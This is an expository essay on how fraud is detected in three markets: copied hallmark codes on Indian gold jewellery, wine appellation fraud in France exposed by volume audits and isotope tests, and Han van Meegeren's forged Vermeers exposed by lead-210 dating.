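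In September 2024 someone wrote to the Bureau of Indian Standards about jewellers and wholesalers in eastern Uttar Pradesh. The correspondence, which the Bureau published as *Urgent Request for Investigation into Non-Compliance with Hallmarking Standards* (2024), alleges that some sellers had put a single genuine code on as many as 100 pieces. The writer also alleged that large wholesalers were running their own illegal laser markers, and that retailers who asked for hallmarked goods could have 100 to 500 pieces taken away, marked and returned within 30 minutes.

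That speed is hard to reconcile with real testing. Five hundred pieces in half an hour is one every 3.6 seconds, even without allowing time to carry the jewellery to the centre and back. The Quality Council of India, passing on feedback from jewellers and centres, told the committee that a bulk order took almost three days. Just recording the steps of preparing a sample took four to five hours. The centres may have become faster since then, but not by enough to explain that speed.

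The allegations are still unproven. The Bureau asked for addresses, bills, photographs and the complainant's identity. The complainant supplied pictures and the names of firms but would not give a name or address, and the correspondence contains no finding.

### Comparing the ring with its record

To counter copying, the Bureau of Indian Standards has inspectors compare jewellery with its entry in the register. The Bureau's rules for jewellers, *Revised Guidelines for Grant, Operation, Surveillance & Cancellation of Certificate of Registration* (2026), took effect in July. An inspector arrives unannounced, picks at least five hallmarked pieces at random and enters their codes in the Bureau's software. The inspector then checks whether each piece matches the jewellery type, weight, photographs, jeweller and assay centre in its entry.

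Suppose a jeweller in Pune has a plain 22-carat ring hallmarked, and a wholesaler in Jaipur copies its code onto forty 18-carat rings with a flower on the band. He marks them all 22K916 and sells them to shops. A customer enters the code from one of them, and the app shows a genuine record of a 22-carat ring. She may notice that the record names a different jeweller from the shop, but she buys the ring because this is normal. The law requires hallmarking only once, at the first sale, and shops often sell pieces that a manufacturer or wholesaler has already had marked.

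An inspector who picks up another of the forty sees this:

| Checked | Register | Ring in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Ring | Ring |
| Marked purity | 22K916 | 22K916 |
| Weight | 4.10 g | 5.62 g |
| Photograph | Plain band | Band with a flower |
| Jeweller | Firm in Pune | Shop's invoice names the Jaipur wholesaler |
| Assay centre | Pune | Shop says Jaipur |

Either the weight or the photograph would be enough to expose the copy. The ring contains about 0.93 grams less gold than its marks indicate, so the wholesaler has kept back about 37 grams across forty rings.

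A more careful forger would copy the design as well, but an 18-carat replica of the same size would still be noticeably lighter than the original, because gold is much denser than the copper and silver in the alloy. The forger could thicken the band to make up the difference, and the inspector would then have to rely on the photograph or a laboratory test.

The inspector cuts, drills or scrapes a sample from a piece for the laboratory. From articles over 2 grams, the inspector takes 2 grams and seals half of it for testing. The jeweller keeps the other half, which must include the hallmark, in case of a dispute. The inspector photographs the article, the scale reading and the sealed envelopes, and takes a selfie beside the shop's sign to prove the visit happened. A jeweller who obstructs random selection breaches the rules. The complainant from Uttar Pradesh had alleged that trade leaders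 told jewellers to hand over pieces chosen in advance.

If the laboratory finds gold more than 40 parts per thousand below the marked purity, the Bureau starts to cancel the registration of the jeweller who had the article hallmarked. For smaller shortfalls it first takes another sample. The assay centre can also lose its recognition. These penalties make it more important to compare the article with the register, because a copied code leads to the wrong people. In the invented case, the laboratory would find a shortfall of 166 parts per thousand, and the register would list the honest jeweller in Pune and the centre that tested his ring properly.

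A buyer who suspects the gold can pay a recognised centre 200 rupees for a fire assay, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' FAQ. But an assay only measures purity, so it can't detect a copied code on gold of the right purity. A seller might use a ring with a copied code to keep the sale off the books, much as the duty dodgers did. A consumer group told the parliamentary committee that many retailers avoid issuing invoices because of the sales tax.

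To expose a copied code, the register also has to hold details that can be checked against the article. Under the June 2026 guidelines, hallmarking centres are to upload each article's weight and photographs "once the provisions are enabled". The requirement was in place by 31 July, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *BIS Introduces New Hallmarking Measures* (2026). The Bureau had earlier planned only a voluntary pilot, described in *Annual Regional Hallmarking Meet held* in the trade magazine Heera Zhaveraat. Most of the 600 million articles marked by March 2026 therefore probably have no photograph on file, so a forger who copies an older code is less likely to be caught.

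Jewellers can now also update a code's status when they sell, melt or take back a piece, but the update is optional. If they all did so, a code marked "sold" on a ring in a shop tray would be an obvious warning.

### Inspections and seizures

How well the comparison deters copying depends on how often inspectors make it. Suppose a shop has copied codes on one piece in twenty, and every copy would fail the comparison. An inspector who checks five pieces at random has a 23% chance of finding at least one copy. If inspectors visit only a fifth of shops each year, the chance of catching this shop in a given year is under 5%.

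The Bureau aims to visit each registered jeweller once a year, but in 2022–23, when there were 158,439 registered jewellers, it received reports on 29,753 market samples. Even if each sample had come from a different shop, they would have covered fewer than one in five jewellers. In November 2026 the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam reported that India's national auditor had found that more than four in five registered jewellers had not been inspected for years.

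The auditor's draft report also found that the Bureau skipped more than 43% of the assay centre audits it was supposed to carry out over five years, according to Business Today's *2,194 gold hallmarking audits missed in five years* (2026). These audits matter because the centres have the equipment and access to put real numbers on false goods.

In August 2026 officials raided a hallmarking centre in Kadapa, Andhra Pradesh, and seized 72.7 grams of gold that had fake marks and no code. They also took a laser machine that they suspect printed the marks, according to ThePrint's *BIS raids hallmarking centre in Andhra’s Kadapa* (2026). The Sentinel's *Assam* (2026) reports that in November, on the eve of the gold-buying festival of Dhanteras, officials seized 24.42 grams with allegedly fake hallmarks from a showroom in Assam. A larger seizure, of 803.99 grams from a Chennai shop in September,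 was of gold with no hallmark, according to Odisha Diary's *BIS seizes 803.99 grams of non-hallmarked gold jewellery in Chennai* (2026).

Unmarked gold is easier to sell where some of it is legal. By March 2026 hallmarking was compulsory in 380 of India's roughly 766 districts. Even in those districts, the law exempts pieces under 2 grams, some traditional stone-set styles and jewellers with a turnover of up to 4 million rupees a year. The consumer group told the committee that traders could stay under the turnover limit by opening new firms in the names of relatives or employees.

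Nobody has measured how the numbers have affected fraud. Sruti Halder, who reviewed the scheme for the Impact and Policy Research Institute in August 2026, notes that the Bureau publishes no compliance rate, meaning the share of gold sold that is hallmarked. There are also no official figures comparing fraud before and after the change. Halder thinks the central database should make large-scale copying harder, but calls this a plausible reason for the design, not a demonstrated effect.

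In 2020–21, laboratories reported on 2,615 samples of hallmarked jewellery and found 297 below standard, by an average of 0.5%. Those results were far better than the ones for unhallmarked gold in 2001 and 2006, but they can't show whether numbering helped, because the year ended three months before numbering began.

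## Wine appellations and fraud by licensed merchants

Growers and merchants sell much of their wine in bulk, so it can't carry a number all the way to the buyer as a gold ring can. Only paperwork ties a tanker of wine to its certificate, so a merchant who has genuine papers for some wine can commit insider fraud by using them to sell other wine. Officials came to suspect fraud in two large French cases, one of them still awaiting judgment, largely by comparing how much wine the merchants sold with how much they could have had.

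### From the Douro to the law of 1935

An appellation is a place name, such as Châteauneuf-du-Pape, that the law reserves for wine made in a defined area according to set rules. One of the oldest belongs to the Douro valley in Portugal, where port comes from. By the 1750s port was selling badly in England, and merchants complained that growers coloured it with elderberry juice. In 1756 the government of the future Marquis of Pombal set up a company to control the trade. Over the next few years the company's surveyors put up granite pillars around the land that could supply the best export wine, and the government ordered growers to tear out their elder trees.

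In the late nineteenth century the phylloxera insect destroyed a large part of France's vineyards, and merchants made up the shortage with wine from elsewhere and with drinks made from raisins and sugar. A law of 1905 punished false statements of origin, and another in 1919 let the courts decide who could use a place name. But the courts mostly looked at where the grapes grew, so a grower inside the boundary could plant high-yielding vines on poor land and still use the name.

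The decree of 30 July 1935 created a national committee, now called INAO, to set the grapes, yields and minimum alcoholic strength for each name as well as its boundary. Growers in Châteauneuf-du-Pape had already worked out similar rules under Baron Le Roy, a local landowner. Le Roy also founded the Côtes du Rhône growers' union in 1929, and Côtes du Rhône became an appellation on 19 November 1937, according to the Syndicat des vignerons des Côtes du Rhône's *Rapport d'activité*.

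### How the controls work today

INAO's map shows, plot by plot, which land qualifies for the Châteauneuf-du-Pape appellation. The appellation's rules list thirteen traditional grapes and set a basic limit of 35 hectolitres per hectare (a hectolitre is 100 litres, or about 133 bottles). A grower with ten qualifying hectares can therefore produce at most 350 hectolitres under the name, or nearly 47,000 bottles.

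European rules require records of wine from the vineyard to the merchant. A vineyard register lists what a grower has planted and where. After the harvest, she declares how much she picked and how much wine she made. She records wine entering and leaving her cellar in another register. When she sells a bulk load to a merchant, a document accompanies the tanker, and the merchant enters the load in his own register when it arrives.

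Tasting is the only one of these routine controls that involves the wine itself. Until 2008 a panel tasted every wine submitted for a French appellation, and since then inspectors have taken samples. A panel can reject a wine that is faulty or untypical, but a competent blend from a cheaper region may well pass.

The limits on yield are one reason to cheat. In 2017 the vineyards of the Rhône Valley produced about 36 hectolitres per hectare, while those making Pays d'Oc, the big regional wine of the Languedoc coast, produced about 64, calculated from the area and volume figures of the Syndicat des vignerons des Côtes du Rhône. Wine with a famous name costs more to grow and sells for more, but in a vat it looks like any other. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/1007* (2021) put the cost of wine fraud in the European Union at €1.3 billion a year, or 3.3% of the sector's sales. The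 regulation treats bulk wine as especially vulnerable because it lacks the label and single-use closure of a bottle.

### The volume audit

Because wine in bulk has no marks, an inspector who wants to check the trail has to add up litres. This is a volume audit. For a single merchant over a given period, and for one kind of wine, the books should satisfy

sales ≤ opening stock + own harvest + purchases − closing stock

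The two sides are not exactly equal because some wine evaporates or goes to waste. A second inequality covers everybody who sells under the name:

total sales ≤ planted area × maximum yield + stock from earlier years

The inspector can do both checks without opening a bottle. If the left side is larger, some of the wine was not what it was sold as, or someone falsified the books.

### The Languedoc Pinot Noir

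The film *Sideways* (2004) set off a craze for Pinot Noir in the United States. E & J Gallo, the Californian wine company, sold a French Pinot Noir under its Red Bicyclette brand for about $9 a bottle. Sieur d'Arques, a wine firm in the Languedoc, supplied it. Much of the wine turned out to be mainly Merlot and Syrah.

The wine was a vin de pays d'Oc, a regional category below the appellations, and the false claim was about the grape. Eight local cooperatives supplied it, and Claude Courset, head of the Carcassonne merchant Ducasse, was the intermediary between producers and Sieur d'Arques. *Guilty verdict for French Pinot Noir counterfeiters* (Millar, 2010) reported that the court called Courset the "kingpin". Over about two years the group passed off 135,000 hectolitres, or 18 million bottles, as Pinot Noir.

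Dr. Vino's *Pinot evil* (2010) cites prices from the news agency AFP of €45 a hectolitre for ordinary red wine and €97 for Pinot Noir. The difference of €52, or 39 cents a bottle, comes to €7.02 million over 135,000 hectolitres, which matches the €7 million that the accused were said to have made. One firm had been paying €58 a hectolitre, so its suppliers got €13 more than the going rate for ordinary red. If the firm sold the wine at the full Pinot Noir price, it kept the other €39, or three quarters of the gain.

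Accounts differ slightly on how officials found out. The trade site Just Drinks reports that during a routine audit at Sieur d'Arques, they noticed that the firm was selling more Pinot Noir than it had bought. In Millar's account, they saw that more was being shipped than the whole region produced. These accounts correspond to the two inequalities above, and the wine may have failed both. At the 2017 Pays d'Oc average of 64 hectolitres per hectare, producing 135,000 hectolitres would take about 2,100 hectares of vines in a single harvest, or half that area over two.

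The audit worked because the officials counted Pinot Noir separately. Pays d'Oc vineyards made 6.88 million hectolitres of wine in 2017. The false wine equalled about 2% of that one year's output, too little to notice if the officials had only checked total Pays d'Oc sales against total capacity.

Tasting did badly by comparison. The 2006 vintage got 83 points from the magazine *Wine Spectator*, and the 2005 won medals at American competitions. Gallo later said that only the 2006 and earlier vintages might have been false. An organiser of one of the competitions said in a comment on Dr. Vino's post that the judges tasted blind but knew the grape variety and the vintage. Knowing the variety perhaps made them less likely to question it. A defence lawyer said that "not a single American consumer complained." This doesn't excuse the fraud, since the buyers had paid for Pinot Noir, but it does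 show that customers were unlikely to discover it.

It is less clear who bought all of the wine. Gallo said it had imported less than 20% of the Pinot Noir the French courts investigated, which would be under 3.6 million bottles. The wine journalist Jim Budd names a second American buyer, Constellation Wines, and puts the total at 18.5 million bottles sold between January 2006 and March 2008. Constellation said it had every reason to believe its wine was genuine.

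On 17 February 2010 a court in Carcassonne convicted twelve defendants. It gave Courset a six-month suspended sentence and a fine of €45,000, and fined Sieur d'Arques €180,000. The appeal court in Montpellier upheld the convictions but changed the penalties. It raised Courset's suspended sentence to nine months and cut his fine to €30,000. It also cut Sieur d'Arques's fine to €150,000 and doubled the fine for the commercial arm of another cooperative, Montblanc, to €80,000. Neither court ordered anyone to serve time in prison.

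Budd reports that Sieur d'Arques made €1.3 million from the fraud, so its final fine was about 12% of its gain. By the forger's calculation in the first section, a fine that size would have left the fraud profitable even if the firm had been certain of getting caught. Losing an American customer may have cost the firm more than the fine.

### Raphaël Michel

The second case is larger, and nobody has yet been convicted of the main charges. The merchant firm Raphaël Michel, based in the Vaucluse, claimed in 2017 to be the leading dealer in bulk Rhône wine. Investigators accuse it of selling wine with no indication of origin as Côtes du Rhône, Côtes du Rhône Villages and Châteauneuf-du-Pape. According to *Les faussaires de Châteauneuf-du-Pape bientôt devant la justice* (Bailleux, 2025), the suspect wine was a mixture from various places.

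Inspectors doubted the quality of wine from the merchant Raphaël Michel in 2016, and customs officers found failings in the firm's accounts. Vinex's *The surprise fall from grace of Raphaël Michel’s Guillaume Ryckwaert* (2017), relaying *Wine Spectator*, reports that a routine audit found "a great number of violations" between October 2013 and March 2017. Police arrested Guillaume Ryckwaert, the chairman, and several managers in the summer of 2017. Ryckwaert got €1 million bail on condition that he stay away from the firm. Lawyers for Ryckwaert and the firm denied wrongdoing.

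Bailleux reports the figure that has come to stand for the case. The firm bought 4% of the output of Châteauneuf-du-Pape and sold 18%.

With those shares, the first inequality leaves 14% of the appellation's output to explain. In principle, the merchant could have been selling wine he bought years before. But for each year of such sales, he would have had to save three and a half years of purchases at the 4% rate. According to Bailleux, investigators also found false entries in the firm's books. The two men accused alongside Ryckwaert are a cellarman and the accountant, whose jobs cover the wine and the books that an audit compares.

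However, the 18% is hard to reconcile with the official count. Châteauneuf-du-Pape made 88,271 hectolitres in 2025, and 14% of that is about 12,400 hectolitres a year. The French fraud office counted only about 10,000 hectolitres of false Châteauneuf in nearly three years. Bailleux does not say which period the shares cover. They may describe one exceptional year, or the official count may be incomplete.

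### How much wine?

Published totals for the case range from 200,000 to 480,000 hectolitres. Most of the confusion comes from the fraud office's annual report for 2017, which contained two numbers. The Connexion's *Massive Côtes du Rhône wine fraud revealed* explains how they are related. Inspectors first found a store of more than 1,000 hectolitres of false Châteauneuf, worth an estimated €700,000. They then established that the firm had put at least 200,000 hectolitres on sale under false Rhône names between October 2013 and June 2016, including the false Châteauneuf. Further investigation raised the total to 480,000.

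The 200,000 hectolitres are part of the 480,000. Fox News (2018) also distinguishes the two figures, reporting that about 20 million litres were offered for sale out of 48 million in the scheme. Mercer's *French watchdog details ‘massive’ misuse of Rhône and Châteauneuf names* gives both figures as well. But The Drinks Business' *Massive scale of Rhône fraud exposed* dates all 480,000 hectolitres to between October 2013 and June 2016, while Bailleux dates them to between 2013 and 2017.

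A longer period can't easily explain the difference. Sales of 200,000 hectolitres over those 33 months would average about 6,000 a month. If the other 280,000 all came in the nine months to March 2017, the firm would have sold 31,000 a month, five times as much, while inspectors were already looking at it. It is more likely that inspectors could prove only 200,000 at first, and that more false wine from the same years came to light later.

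Agra's *Labruyère cherche à reprendre Raphaël Michel* gives the third number, nearly 450,000 hectolitres over three years, without citing a source. It is close enough to 480,000 that it could be the same total counted slightly differently. An earlier figure of 300,000 dates from the time of the arrests, when the investigation had just become public.

The fraud office described the 480,000 hectolitres as 15% of Côtes du Rhône production, which implies production of 3.2 million. That is more than the 2.5 million the whole Rhône Valley made in 2017 but far less than three years of harvests, so the office seems to have compared several years of false wine with one good year of real wine. Spread over three years, the false wine comes to 160,000 hectolitres a year, or about 6% of the 2017 harvest.

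The estimated loss is €76.5 million, or €159 a hectolitre. That is three times the margin on the Languedoc Pinot Noir, though the victims' loss may include more than the price difference.

### The prosecution

The case has moved slowly. Ryckwaert appeared in court alone in July 2023, in a French guilty-plea procedure that covered only some of the allegations. The investigating judge in Carpentras dropped the case because of procedural errors. The Rhône growers' and merchants' organisations, which had joined the case as civil parties, appealed.

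In August 2025 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overruled the judge and sent Ryckwaert, the cellarman and the accountant for trial in Carpentras. All three face charges of organised fraud and deceiving buyers about the goods. Ryckwaert also faces charges of forgery and fraudulent use of an appellation. Writing that November, Bailleux expected a judgment in the second half of 2026, but there seems to be no verdict yet.

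Ryckwaert's lawyer, Olivier Morice, told *Le Parisien* that if the court found against his client, people should ask serious questions about how the whole Rhône Valley makes its wine. Morice is defending a client and offered no evidence against other firms, but nobody knows how many merchants with smaller gaps in their books have passed an audit.

Before any verdict, Carrefour and other large customers cancelled their contracts with the firm, and a court put it under administration. It owed €38 million by the time the Labruyère wine group offered to take it over. The authorities also seized €833,000 from Ryckwaert's personal accounts.

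### What counting misses

A volume audit is only as reliable as the harvest declarations it starts from. Suppose the grower with ten hectares has a bad year and makes 250 hectolitres instead of the 350 that the rules allow. She declares 350 and buys 100 hectolitres of ordinary red off the books at €80 a hectolitre. If she sells it at €700 a hectolitre, the value the fraud office put on the false Châteauneuf it found, she makes €62,000 on the bought wine. Her sales match her declaration, her declaration is within the limit, and the merchant who buys the wine has valid-looking papers. An inspector could detect the fraud only by checking the vines shortly before the harvest or the vats shortly after it.

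A merchant can also swap wines. He buys 1,000 hectolitres of real Châteauneuf, sells it for cash to a friend who will bottle it under a private label, and ships the same amount of cheaper wine with the original papers. Inspectors who compare the volumes of Châteauneuf he bought and sold will find that they match. He earns less this way than by selling Châteauneuf he never bought, because he has to pay for the real wine first, so the audit at least makes the fraud more expensive.

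Blending rules can also let a merchant sell more wine under a grape's name than he bought of that grape. Dr. Vino points out that American law let a wine named after one grape contain up to 25% of other varieties. A merchant who bought 75,000 hectolitres of real Pinot Noir could therefore lawfully sell 100,000 as Pinot Noir in the United States, if no stricter rule applied. An auditor would have to divide the limit by 0.75 before accusing anyone of fraud.

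The regional check can't detect small frauds. In September 2025 a French court convicted a Champagne producer named Chopin over fake Champagne made by adding flavourings and carbon dioxide to still wine from the Ardèche and Spain. Vinetur's *French winemaker sentenced for counterfeit Champagne as appeal adds uncertainty* reports an official estimate of more than half a million bottles in 2022 and 2023. The court fined him €100,000 and his holding company €300,000, and he has appealed, as Decanter's *Fake Champagne* also reports. Half a million bottles is 3,750 hectolitres, less than 0.2% of the 2.33 million hectolitres Champagne made in 2017. The false wine in the Rhône case, at about 6%, was also smaller than the 8.2% fall in world wine output in 2017, so catching either fraud would take an audit of the firm.

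Better record-keeping does not solve the problem of false declarations. In *Review of capability of methods for the verification of country of origin*, Grundy, Hird and colleagues (2024) considered putting food records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter afterwards. They concluded that there is currently no way to confirm that the information people enter is genuine. The grower's false figure of 350 hectolitres would still be false on a blockchain, and it would be harder to correct.

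### What isotopes record

To get past the papers, an inspector needs an assay of the wine. The main one for origin relies on isotopes, heavier and lighter forms of the same element. Most carbon atoms are carbon-12 and about one in ninety is carbon-13, and living things take them up in slightly different proportions. Laboratories express the proportion in a sample as a deviation from an agreed standard, in parts per thousand:

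δ = (ratio in sample ÷ ratio in standard − 1) × 1,000

Carbon in the alcohol mainly shows which plant the sugar came from. Sugar cane and maize take in carbon dioxide by a chemical route that admits more carbon-13 than the vine's. Alcohol from grapes has a carbon-13 value of around −27, and alcohol from cane sugar around −12. If a tenth of the alcohol comes from cane sugar, the value is 0.9 × (−27) + 0.1 × (−12) = −25.5. Sugar beet uses the same route as the vine, so laboratories test for beet sugar with nuclear magnetic resonance, which measures how much heavy hydrogen sits at particular positions in the alcohol molecule.

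Oxygen gives more information about where the grapes grew. The water in wine began as rain, which the vine took up from the soil. Clouds lose heavy oxygen first as they move inland and uphill, so the rain there contains less of it. In hot, dry weather, water with light oxygen evaporates first from the leaves and berries, so the grapes end up with a higher share of heavy oxygen. The ratio of heavy to light oxygen in a wine therefore depends on the vineyard's location and the weather before harvest, and it varies from year to year at the same vineyard.

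Laboratories can make errors when distilling the alcohol, so the Joint Research Centre's *Enhancing wine authenticity* (2026) introduced a check on that step. A laboratory distils a 400-millilitre bottle of water and alcohol, at about 11% by volume, as if it were wine, and sees whether its results match the bottle's certified isotope values. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, writes that combining the isotope methods can determine where a wine came from. Grundy and colleagues are more cautious, writing that a laboratory can test whether a sample is consistent with the place on its label, but that methods for naming the origin of an unknown sample are unavailable or extremely limited. Their caution seems right, because the answer depends on what the laboratory has for comparison.

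### The European databank

Because the numbers change every year, the European Union's member states collect wines of known origin each year for a common databank. Laboratories make these wines themselves from fresh grapes, following set instructions, so that no merchant can interfere. The chosen vineyards must reflect each country's geography and its share of wines with protected names. At least a quarter of the samples must come from the same plots as the year before, which helps separate the effect of the weather from that of the place.

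Under the 2021 regulation, the laboratories must submit their results by 31 October of the year after the harvest. Shops sell many cheap reds before they are a year old, so much of a vintage may be sold before its reference data are complete.

The regulation also lets countries have the organisation that manages an appellation collect the grapes when the laboratories don't have enough staff, though the laboratories still coordinate the work. The organisation then supplies reference samples for a databank that could later be used to incriminate its own members. Grundy and colleagues stress that the validity of any such test depends on the number and authenticity of its reference samples.

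The fewer reference wines a laboratory has, the more genuine wines it is likely to suspect wrongly. Suppose it has 19 from one district and year, and treats any wine outside their range as suspect. A genuine new wine is equally likely to rank anywhere among the twenty, so it has a 2 in 20 chance of being the highest or lowest and looking suspicious. With 199 reference wines, the chance falls to 1 in 100. Widening the range protects honest growers but lets more false wine through. Measuring several isotopes and trace elements together usually helps, though the reference wines must then cover the natural variation in each.

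Blending makes false wine harder to detect by its oxygen isotopes. In an invented example, genuine wine from a district has oxygen values between 2 and 6 in some year, with an average of 4. If a merchant mixes three parts of a hot-country wine with a value of 8 into seven parts of average genuine wine, the mixture's value is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2. That is inside the genuine range, though 30% of the wine comes from elsewhere. By blending wines from several places, he can aim for whatever value he likes. The mixed wines in the Rhône case would have posed this difficulty, but it is not public whether the evidence includes isotope results.

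Isotope tests are also weak at separating neighbouring districts. They may tell a Rhône wine from one grown in northern Spain or Germany, but Châteauneuf-du-Pape lies within the southern Rhône and gets much the same rain and sun as the vineyards around it. A test would therefore struggle to catch a merchant selling ordinary Côtes du Rhône as Châteauneuf, which is a profitable substitution. It also would not have exposed the false Pinot Noir if the Merlot and Syrah grew in the Languedoc, as the label said, because the oxygen isotopes would have matched the place.

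The Commission releases the measurements only to authorities and courts, because fraudsters could use them to adjust their blends. This makes it harder for a forger to test wines privately and submit only those that pass. A merchant can still buy genuine bottles and pay a commercial laboratory to analyse them, but he would have to do that for each vintage.

Secrecy also harms honest users. Food companies told Grundy and colleagues that many databases are closed to them and that they often can't tell how good or recent the contents are. The review concludes that many reference databases are inadequate or outdated. The Commission had admitted in 2021 that missing data could delay investigations, or cause them to fail and let counterfeit wine reach the market.

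Under the regulation, inspectors may have to release a wine before they receive the data they need to check it. When they request reference data from a laboratory in the wine's country of origin, the laboratory has a month to reply, and longer if it gives a reason. But if the wine arrived in bulk without an electronic record, inspectors can make the buyer hold it for at most ten working days.

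## Forged paintings made to satisfy experts and laboratories

An inspector can check a wine merchant's sales against the harvests that growers declared, but Johannes Vermeer, who died in Delft in 1675, left no comparable record of his work. About three dozen of his paintings survive, and nobody knows how many he made, so an unknown one could still turn up. When one does, its certificate is usually a scholar's written opinion that Vermeer painted it.

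Three kinds of evidence bear on that opinion. Specialists in style compare the painting's composition, brushwork and light with those of accepted works. Provenance, or ownership history, is the chain of sales, inventories and labels leading back to the artist. Laboratories analyse the canvas, the pigments and the ageing of the paint. Only the laboratory work is an assay, and it can often date the materials but can seldom identify the painter.

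### The Vermeer that scholars expected

Critics had come to dismiss the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren's own work as third-rate. In 1932 he moved to the south of France and began forging seventeenth-century paintings. Grøn's *Den falske Vermeer*, a Danish school text on the case, explains how he chose his subject. Vermeer's contemporaries had thought him a good judge of Italian art, and several historians had concluded that he must have visited Italy when young and studied Caravaggio. Caravaggio had painted the supper at Emmaus, where two disciples recognise the risen Christ as he blesses the bread, so van Meegeren forged a Vermeer of that scene.

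He copied a hand from one genuine Vermeer, a wine jug from another and the plates from a third, and imitated the colours and brushstrokes. Historians had recorded such details to help them recognise real Vermeers, so he was in effect following their criteria.

Van Meegeren also prepared for laboratory tests. Oil paint takes decades to harden fully, and by then it is very difficult to dissolve, so examiners tested suspect pictures with solvents. Van Meegeren mixed phenol formaldehyde into his paint and baked the picture at 100 to 120 °C, which turned the mixture into Bakelite, an early plastic that alcohol does not soften. He rolled the canvas around a cylinder to crack the paint and washed India ink into the cracks to imitate old dirt. He used a real seventeenth-century canvas from which he had scraped most of an earlier picture.

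For the ownership history, he invented a rich Dutch family with a hidden collection. He said one of its women, who was in love with him, had moved to Italy and needed money. He claimed he could not name her because the fascist government forbade the export of valuable art. This accounted for the missing paperwork and gave buyers a reason not to ask for it.

In September 1937 an intermediary showed the *Emmaus* to Abraham Bredius, the leading Vermeer expert of the time. In 1932 Bredius had publicly rejected one supposed Vermeer, though in the same article he praised another that now appears in lists of van Meegeren's fakes. He declared the *Emmaus* genuine and called it "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft" in *The Burlington Magazine*. The usual laboratory tests gave no reason to doubt him. By the end of the year the Rembrandt Society had bought the picture for 520,000 guilders,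 and it went to the Boijmans museum in Rotterdam.

By 1943 buyers had bought five more of his forged Vermeers and two paintings in the manner of Pieter de Hooch. Grøn notes that the paintings varied a good deal in quality. Most museums had put their real Vermeers into storage during the war, so buyers had little to compare the new ones with. Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* that the later forgeries also succeeded because experts, having accepted the *Emmaus* as a Vermeer, judged the next candidate partly by its likeness to the *Emmaus*.

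### A confession and a committee

Van Meegeren's forgeries came to light because he confessed, not because an expert caught him. In May 1945 Allied officers found his *Christ with the Adulteress* in the collection of Hermann Göring, the Nazi leader, and investigators traced it back to him. The Dutch authorities arrested him for selling a national treasure to the enemy. In July he announced that he had painted it, along with seven others, including the *Emmaus*. Many people thought he was lying to escape the charge, so he painted another fake Vermeer under guard.

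The court appointed an international committee under the Belgian chemist Paul Coremans, which found that most of van Meegeren's tricks had left traces. The paint contained Bakelite and a second twentieth-century resin. The ink lay in places that dust would never have reached. RKD Studies' *Counting Vermeer* reports that the surface cracks in genuine old paintings correspond to those in an X-ray, but the forgeries had many more cracks on the surface than in the X-ray. An X-ray of *The Last Supper* revealed a hunting scene underneath, and van Meegeren's papers included a receipt for a hunting scene by the painter Hondius. A photograph of the lost Hondius surfaced in 1948 and matched the X-ray.

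The *Adulteress* also contained cobalt blue, which did not exist in Vermeer's time. According to Grøn, van Meegeren chose it to save money, because the right blue came from expensive lapis lazuli. *Wei-lun Toh tells a story of forgery and chemical detectives* instead describes traces of cobalt blue mixed into the expensive blue. If so, van Meegeren may not have known it was there.

In November 1947 the court sentenced him to a year in prison for forgery and fraud. He died on 30 December without serving it.

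Some buyers and critics still refused to believe him. They objected that the committee had let a swindler choose which pictures it examined. The evidence was also weaker for the *Emmaus*, which contained no cobalt blue and showed only hints of an earlier picture under the paint. Jean Decoen, a Brussels restorer, argued in 1951 that the *Emmaus* and the *Last Supper* were real Vermeers. Daniël van Beuningen, who had paid 1.6 million guilders for the *Last Supper*, sued Coremans for £500,000. He died before the court ruled for Coremans in 1958.

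### Lead-210

Keisch, Feller and colleagues (1967) devised a test that did not depend on van Meegeren's testimony, using the white lead that artists had painted with for centuries. Lead ore contains a little uranium, which decays through a series of elements that includes radium-226, with a half-life of 1,600 years, and later lead-210, a radioactive form of lead with a half-life of 22 years. In undisturbed ore, the decay of radium replaces lead-210 as fast as it decays, so the two have equal activity, measured in decays per minute.

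Smelting upsets this balance because the lead-210 stays with the metal while most of the radium goes into the slag. Keisch's *The Mysterious Box* (1970) compares the series to lakes joined by waterfalls. If somebody blocks most of the flow from an upper lake, the lake below drains until its outflow matches the trickle still coming in. Lead-210 in the pigment likewise declines until its activity equals that of the leftover radium, which takes a century or more.

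The activity that the lead-210 had when somebody made the pigment is

P₀ = R + (P − R) × 2^(t/22)

where P is the lead-210 activity now, R the radium activity and t the age of the pigment in years. Chemists find P by counting the decays of polonium-210, a descendant of lead-210 that is easier to measure.

This equation cannot date a painting, because nobody knows P₀. The team measured from almost nothing to 170 decays per minute per gram of lead in ores from different mines. But an examiner can assume that the claimed date is right and check whether the resulting P₀ is believable. In 68 samples of processed lead and white lead, the most common starting value was about 16, and the highest were between 100 and 200.

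For the *Emmaus*, Grøn gives a P of 8.5 and an R of 0.8. If Vermeer had painted it 300 years before the test, 13.6 half-lives would have passed, and the multiplier would be about 12,700. P₀ would then be about 98,000, which requires an ore that was more than a tenth uranium. Ordinary rock contains about three parts per million. If the paint was 30 years old, P₀ would be about 21, which is quite normal. The same sum for the other three forgeries that Grøn lists gives similar results:

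| Painting | P | R | P₀ if 300 years old | P₀ if 30 years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Supper at Emmaus* | 8.5 | 0.8 | 98,000 | 21 |
| *Washing of the Feet* | 12.6 | 0.26 | 157,000 | 32 |
| *Woman Reading Music* | 10.3 | 0.3 | 127,000 | 26 |
| *Woman Playing a Lute* | 8.2 | 0.17 | 102,000 | 21 |

Measurement error does not change the conclusion. The margins of error for the *Emmaus* were 1.4 on P and 0.3 on R. Moving P and R by twice their margins, towards the values expected of a genuine Vermeer, still gives a P₀ of about 55,000.

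Grøn and Toh date the result to 1967, but the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Art Forgery* dates it to 1968. The later date is more likely because the March 1967 paper tests only two imaginary paintings.

Gypsum, a common filler, can make old paint seem modern in this test. When Keisch and his colleagues mixed 10% gypsum into white lead, the radium reading dropped to about a quarter of its true value. Some mineral pigments are radioactive enough to make modern paint seem old. Examiners therefore need about 20 milligrams of nearly pure white lead. Even an accurate result only separates old paint from modern, so a fake made in Vermeer's lifetime would pass.

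### Beltracchi's missing pictures

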